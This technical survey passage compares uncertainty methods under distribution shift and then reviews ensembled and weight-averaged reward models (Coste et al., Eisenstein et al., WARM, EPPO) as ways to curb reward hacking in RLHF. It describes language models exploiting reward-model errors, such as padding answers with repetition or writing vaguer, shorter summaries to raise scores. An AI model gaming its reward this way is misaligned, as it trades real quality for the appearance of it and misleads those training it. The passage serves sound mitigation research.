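*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods on six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world distribution shifts. The image tasks were to identify animals at new camera locations (iWildCam), classify land use in satellite images from later years (FMoW), recognise genetic treatments of cells from new laboratory batches (RxRx1), and estimate wealth from satellite images (PovertyMap). The text tasks were to detect toxic comments (CivilComments) and predict the star ratings given by new reviewers (Amazon).

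On every task except PovertyMap, the researchers fine-tuned pre-trained networks, starting all members of an ensemble from the same pre-trained network. The ensembles had five members (four on CivilComments), and SWAG used ten draws per prediction. The table gives results on shifted data, in per cent.

| Task | Score: single network | Score: SWAG | Score: ensemble | Score: SWAG ensemble | ECE: single network | ECE: SWAG | ECE: ensemble | ECE: SWAG ensemble |
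|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 28.0 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 11.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| FMoW | 31.0 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 | 52.6 | 50.1 | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| RxRx1 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| CivilComments | 42.0 | 44.8 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 35.3 | 19.7 | 34.9 | 18.3 |
| Amazon | 45.3 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 44.3 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |

The score is accuracy on FMoW's worst region, on CivilComments' worst demographic group, for the Amazon reviewer at the tenth percentile, and on all of RxRx1. For iWildCam, it is a measure that weights rare and common species equally. The ECE figures for FMoW and CivilComments also cover only the worst region or group.

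On the image tasks in the table, ensembles were more accurate than SWAG and far better calibrated. Ensembling SWAG models instead of ordinary ones changed little, except that it raised the score on iWildCam. On PovertyMap, the differences in accuracy were too noisy to be significant, but ensembles were again better calibrated.

Other methods that need only one training run were less consistent. The Laplace approximation, which here fits a Gaussian to the last layer's weights after training, had the lowest ECE of these methods on iWildCam (5.3%), but its accuracy on RxRx1 was only 1.0%. Bayes by Backprop, which learns a mean and a variance for each weight, had some results opposite to those of ensembles. Applied to the last layer, it raised the score to 53.7% on CivilComments and 52.7% on Amazon, but its accuracy on RxRx1 was less than half that of an ordinary network. It was also more overconfident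 on Amazon, with an ECE of 15.4%.

Ordinary ensembles barely helped on the text tasks. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members started so close together that they converged to the same solution. This cannot be the whole explanation, because members on the image tasks also started from a shared pre-trained network, apart from a new last layer, and those ensembles helped a great deal. The amount of fine-tuning was similar too, at 84,000 weight updates on CivilComments (text) and 97,000 on iWildCam (images). Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a small language model, so the problem may be specific to it.

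On CivilComments, SWAG was well calibrated only on the worst group. Over all comments, its ECE was 15.2%, compared with 1.2% for a single network, because it was underconfident. SWAG seems to have lowered confidence generally, which improved calibration where the network was very overconfident and worsened it elsewhere. A high temperature could have a similar effect.

Pooling SWAG models can also lower their confidence too far, as it did with Rahaman and Thiery's temperature-scaled networks. On clean CIFAR-10 images, SWAG ensembles were underconfident and had an ECE of 9.9%, against 1.0% for ordinary ensembles. With the strongest corruption, SWAG ensembles had an ECE of 8.2%, ordinary ensembles 7.5%, and SWAG alone 1.8%.

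### Improvement for the extra computation

The next table gives a rough comparison of the methods' compute efficiency, based on Seligmann and colleagues' results. Each value is the fall in NLL on shifted data divided by the number of forward passes beyond the first. A negative value means that the method made the NLL worse.

| Task | SWAG, nine extra passes | Ensemble, three or four extra passes |
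|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| FMoW, worst region | 0.058 | 0.498 |
| RxRx1 | −0.039 | 0.380 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| Amazon | −0.003 | 0.004 |

Per pass, ensembles gained at least five times as much as SWAG on the three image tasks, while SWAG gained more on CivilComments. These figures may understate SWAG's gain per pass, since fewer draws might have given much of the same improvement. SWAG does better when gains are measured against extra training. On iWildCam, it took 1.5 times as long as ordinary training and lowered the NLL by 0.197, or about 0.39 per full extra run. The ensemble took four extra runs and lowered the NLL by 0.446, or 0.11 per run.

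Sampling only the last layer could remove most of SWAG's extra arithmetic, because the earlier layers would need to run only once. E3 saves computation inside a sparse model in a similar way. On iWildCam, this version had an NLL of 1.295 and an ECE of 10.4%, about the same as full SWAG's 1.317 and 11.7%. On FMoW, it kept about two thirds of full SWAG's NLL improvement. On Amazon, its NLL was 0.802, better than full SWAG's 0.840.

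A duo adds only 0.1 to 0.2 of a forward pass, plus the fine-tuning of a small network. It probably improves ranking the most for the computation it uses, though the published results cannot be compared directly. Both *Asymmetric Duos* and *Beyond Deep Ensembles* used iWildCam, but the first compared duos with temperature-scaled networks and the second used unscaled ones. Part of the NLL improvement in the table above may therefore come from correcting overconfidence, which temperature scaling could also have done, at least where the shift was mild.

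The experiments with duos covered only image classification. Text would be a useful next test, because ensembles of DistilBERT models with shared pre-training gained almost nothing there. A sidekick with its own pre-training would start from different weights, so it might disagree with the large model even where the members of those ensembles agreed with one another.

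## Averaged and ensembled reward models

Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Scoring these answers is a harder test for ensembles and averaged weights than classifying a fixed set of distribution-shifted images, because the language model keeps changing its answers to raise its score and so drifts toward answers that the reward model overrates.

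### How a language model exploits a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\bigr),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into the probability that $y^+$ is better.

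The simplest use of the scores is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights to maximise

$$\mathbb E\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the same model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it.

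Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. Typically, the score and the true quality rise together at first, then the quality falls while the score keeps rising. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, give an example from a model trained against a single reward model. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, it named the right one and then repeatedly said that the airport is a major hub and a popular destination. The reward model had apparently learned to favour long answers regardless of content.

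*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) traces such errors to distribution shift, as the answers move away from those in the preference data, and to label noise. For example, the people who compared answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

Several reward models can expose some of these errors. Suppose the score from model $i$ is

$$r_i(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(x,y)+e_i(x,y),$$

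where $r^*$ is the true quality, $b$ is an error that all the models share and $e_i$ is the model's own error. If one model overrates an answer because of its own error, the others will usually score that answer lower. Averaging then dilutes the error, and the spread of the scores gives a warning. The shared error $b$ survives averaging and adds nothing to the spread.

### Three ways of combining scores

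Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores of k reward models:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{mean}}&=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\\
R_{\text{worst}}&=\min_i r_i,\\
R_{\text{penalised}}&=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\,(r_i-R_{\text{mean}})^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The last rule subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. With three reward models and $\lambda=0.5$, the rules can each choose a different answer:

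| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 4, 2 | **5.0** | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 5, 4, 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | **3.7** |
| C | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | **3.5** | 3.5 |

The mean selects A because of one very high score, which may be an error. The worst-case rule selects C, which has the highest minimum score. The penalised rule selects B because its better average outweighs the penalty for a little disagreement.

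The last two rules need scores on a common scale, which the training loss does not provide. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt leaves its predicted preferences unchanged. If the third model in the table scored each answer 3 points higher, the mean would rank the answers as before, but the worst-case rule would rank C last instead of first. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

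### Reward models that share pre-training

Coste and colleagues simulated human labellers with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. The gold model also judged the final answers, so the researchers could see when the small models' scores diverged from the "true" quality. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the small reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model with different random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers swapped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

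With the 44-million-weight reward models and best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules beat a single reward model. The gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 70% to 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. Reward hacking did not occur with the worst-case and penalised rules, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

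Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules only reduced it. Adding a small penalty of $\beta=0.01$ prevented it without noticeably lowering quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers significantly worse.

The table gives win rates, which are easier to interpret than percentages of a score. The labels were noisy. Each win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the gold model scored the ensemble's answer higher than a single reward model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

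| Rule | Best-of-n, 7 million weights | Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning, 7 million | Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7 | 72.3 | 50.8 | 56.2 |
| Penalised | 61.3 | 73.8 | 59.0 | 63.1 |

Penalising disagreement between reward models added 2 to 4 points in best-of-n sampling and 7 to 8 in reinforcement learning. Averaging the smallest reward models brought almost no improvement in reinforcement learning. The exact reinforcement-learning gains are uncertain because they varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model the ensemble was compared with.

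The penalty seems to have helped by limiting how far the language model moved toward answers the reward models disagreed about. When the language model trained on the mean score of noisy reward models, the variance between their scores, which measures this disagreement, rose about 2.5-fold. With the penalised rule, it rose only about 20%. Coste and colleagues also found that a reward model's loss on held-out data did not predict how easily a language model could exploit it.

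### Reward models with different pre-training

The labels in that experiment were swapped at random, so the resulting errors probably differed between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and found ensembles less effective. They also tested whether ensemble members should share their pre-training. They pre-trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights) and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

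The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and summarising news articles without adding unsupported claims (XSum/NLI). For XSum/NLI, the reward came from a classifier that predicted whether the article supported the summary.

On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For TL;DR at the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more over which answer was best. When two models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared pre-training and 26% if they did not. Picking the best of 64 raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 when the same reward model did the picking and the scoring. The chosen summaries averaged 2.63 when scored by other models with the same pre-training, and 2.35 when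 scored by models with different pre-training. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared when a separately pre-trained model did the scoring, and only about half as much disappeared when the scoring model shared pre-training.

The next table gives win rates, in per cent, over the language model's unselected answers. The reward models had 3 billion weights, each ensemble had five members, and a larger reward model was the judge.

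| Reward model | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Shared pre-training, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Shared pre-training, worst case | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Different pre-training, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Different pre-training, worst case | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Different pre-training accounted for more than half of the ensemble's gain on TL;DR and almost a third on Helpfulness. Unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the mean did better than the worst-case rule. It also did slightly better than subtracting the standard deviation of the scores. On TL;DR with the smallest reward models, however, the conservative rules did slightly better, so a penalty for disagreement may be most useful when the reward models are weak or their labels are noisy.

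In reinforcement learning, ensembles delayed reward hacking. These are the judge's scores on Helpfulness with the smallest reward models and the mean rule:

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Single | Shared pre-training | Different pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

A weaker penalty lets the language model optimise the reward further. With a single reward model, quality was already falling at a penalty of 0.05. With the ensembles, it did not fall until 0.025, and the ensemble whose members had different pre-training lost the least. With the largest reward models, the ensembles' scores on this task were still rising at 0.01. That result may be too favourable, because the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Using PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, as the judge revealed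 more reward hacking.

### An error that every member shared

On XSum/NLI, ensembles improved the results only slightly and could not fix a flaw that all their members shared. Language models trained on this reward quickly began to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that the article might not support. This happened whether the reward came from any single member, including those with different pre-training, or from the whole ensemble.

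On TL;DR, training on the ensemble instead made the summaries twice as long, even though the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. The reward models had all learned this weak preference and extended it far beyond the lengths in their training data. In the notation above, the preference for length is part of $b$. All the members share it, so all three rules reward it.

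Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They recommend methods that measure how far an answer is from the preference data.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

Ramé and colleagues' method, WARM (weight averaged reward models), makes a soup of the reward models, so scoring an answer takes a single pass. They fine-tuned ten reward models on TL;DR from a small version of PaLM, a Google language model, using different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. To increase diversity, they started from three different points in the earlier fine-tuning run that taught the model to write summaries. They ranked the reward models by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries from other language models,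 then averaged the weights of the best M.

For two reward models, averaging the weights gave nearly the same accuracy on these unfamiliar summaries as averaging the scores. Ramé and colleagues argue that the methods differ more when labels are noisy. They use Lin and colleagues' simplified model, which multiplies feature-selecting weights by scoring weights. Suppose a training run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. Both sets of weights contain the feature in runs that learn it, and neither does in other runs. Averaging many runs' scores therefore gives the feature a weight proportional to $p_j$. Averaging the weights instead scales the feature by $p_j$ in each set, so its weight in the output becomes $p_j^2$.

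For example, if 90% of runs learn that a good summary covers the main point, and 20% learn a quirk that happens to fit some mislabelled pairs, then in an ensemble the quirk has 22% as much influence as the main point (0.2 against 0.9). After weight averaging, it has 5% as much (0.04 against 0.81).

To test this, the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels and compared a weight average of two reward models with an ensemble of the same two. The weight average reproduced far fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble. It also fitted the correct training labels slightly less well, but it was more accurate on summaries unlike the training data.

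The argument applies to errors that vary between runs. If nearly every run learns to reward length, $p_j$ is close to one and squaring it changes little. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably keep such a bias. This limitation matters because they attribute much label noise to people falling back on simple criteria such as length, bullet points and politeness, whereas they swapped labels at random. Squaring also weakens any useful feature that few runs learn. A subtle sign of accuracy that 30% of runs learn would keep 9% of its full weight instead of 30%.

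### WARM's results

Ramé and colleagues compared WARM with the two best single reward models and with an ensemble that averaged their scores. A larger version of PaLM, which had labelled the training pairs, also judged the results. A separate, larger reward model scored the summaries as a further check.

In the best-of-n sampling experiments, up to 8 summaries per post came from one language model and up to 1,000 from another. The larger reward model consistently scored WARM's selections higher than those of the ensemble and both single models, and averaging six reward models led to higher scores than averaging two. Summaries that WARM selected beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons. No other method won more than half its comparisons against WARM with six models.

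A language model trained by reinforcement learning with six averaged reward models beat the model it started from in 99.8% of comparisons after 3,500 steps. It won 79.4% of comparisons against a language model trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. Quality still collapsed eventually, but later than with a single reward model. Averaging ten reward models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise peak quality, possibly because the last four were less accurate.

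The two-member ensemble remained prone to early reward hacking and did significantly worse than WARM with two models. This is the fairest comparison because both used the same two reward models. The researchers limited the ensemble to two members to save computation, so they did not compare WARM with six models to an ensemble of six. The ensemble also used only the mean of its members' rewards, without penalizing disagreement. The judge model had labelled the training data, so the win rates measure how well the summaries matched its preferences, which may differ from people's.

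### What averaging the weights gives up

Weight averaging requires reward models that share their pre-training, as WARM's do. It therefore can't be used on ensembles that combine different architectures, or on the more diverse ensembles that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

An averaged reward model also gives only one score per answer, so developers cannot penalise disagreement between models. Ramé and colleagues concede both limits but note that, in Eisenstein and colleagues' work, the plain mean often did as well as rules that account for uncertainty. Coste and colleagues' reinforcement-learning results suggest that losing the penalty can matter more, at least with noisy labels. Developers also lose a warning sign, because growing variance between the scores can show that the language model is moving toward answers the reward models cannot judge reliably. Keeping the original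 reward models and running them on an occasional sample of answers would restore the warning with little extra computation, but it would not add a disagreement penalty to the reward for every answer.

A developer could also combine the two methods by averaging the weights of reward models that share pre-training, then ensembling a few such averages with different pre-training. The ensemble would keep some disagreement among its members and need only one forward pass per pre-trained model. Neither Ramé and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues tested this combination.

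### A later comparison

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a method called EPPO with two baselines, WARM and ensembles. They define a layer's energy loss as the sum of the absolute values entering it minus the sum of the absolute values leaving it. Energy loss in the final layer rose during reinforcement learning, most of all for answers that showed reward hacking. EPPO does not change the reward model, but subtracts a penalty from the reward when the energy loss differs from its value before reinforcement learning.

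Using Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, Miao and colleagues compared EPPO's answers with each baseline's and had GPT-4 choose the better answer. On questions from a helpfulness dataset, EPPO won 56% of its comparisons against WARM, tied 33% and lost 11%. The table gives EPPO's wins minus its losses, in percentage points, so a smaller number means a stronger baseline.

| Baseline | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR |
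|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 |
| Single reward model with KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| Ensemble, penalised | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 |
| WARM | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 |

WARM did better than the mean ensemble on all four datasets. Its average margin of 35 points was close to those of the worst-case and penalised ensembles (both 36), although each method did better on some datasets than on others. On these figures, WARM made up for having no disagreement penalty while running one reward model instead of several. But a single reward model with an ordinary KL penalty also averaged 36 points, and it needs no additional reward models.

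These comparisons are indirect because each baseline was compared only with EPPO, and a method that does well against one opponent may do worse against another. EPPO beat every baseline on every dataset, but Miao and colleagues have an interest in its success. They have less reason to favour one baseline over another, so the order among the baselines is more credible than EPPO's lead, though it still depends on how carefully they tuned each one.
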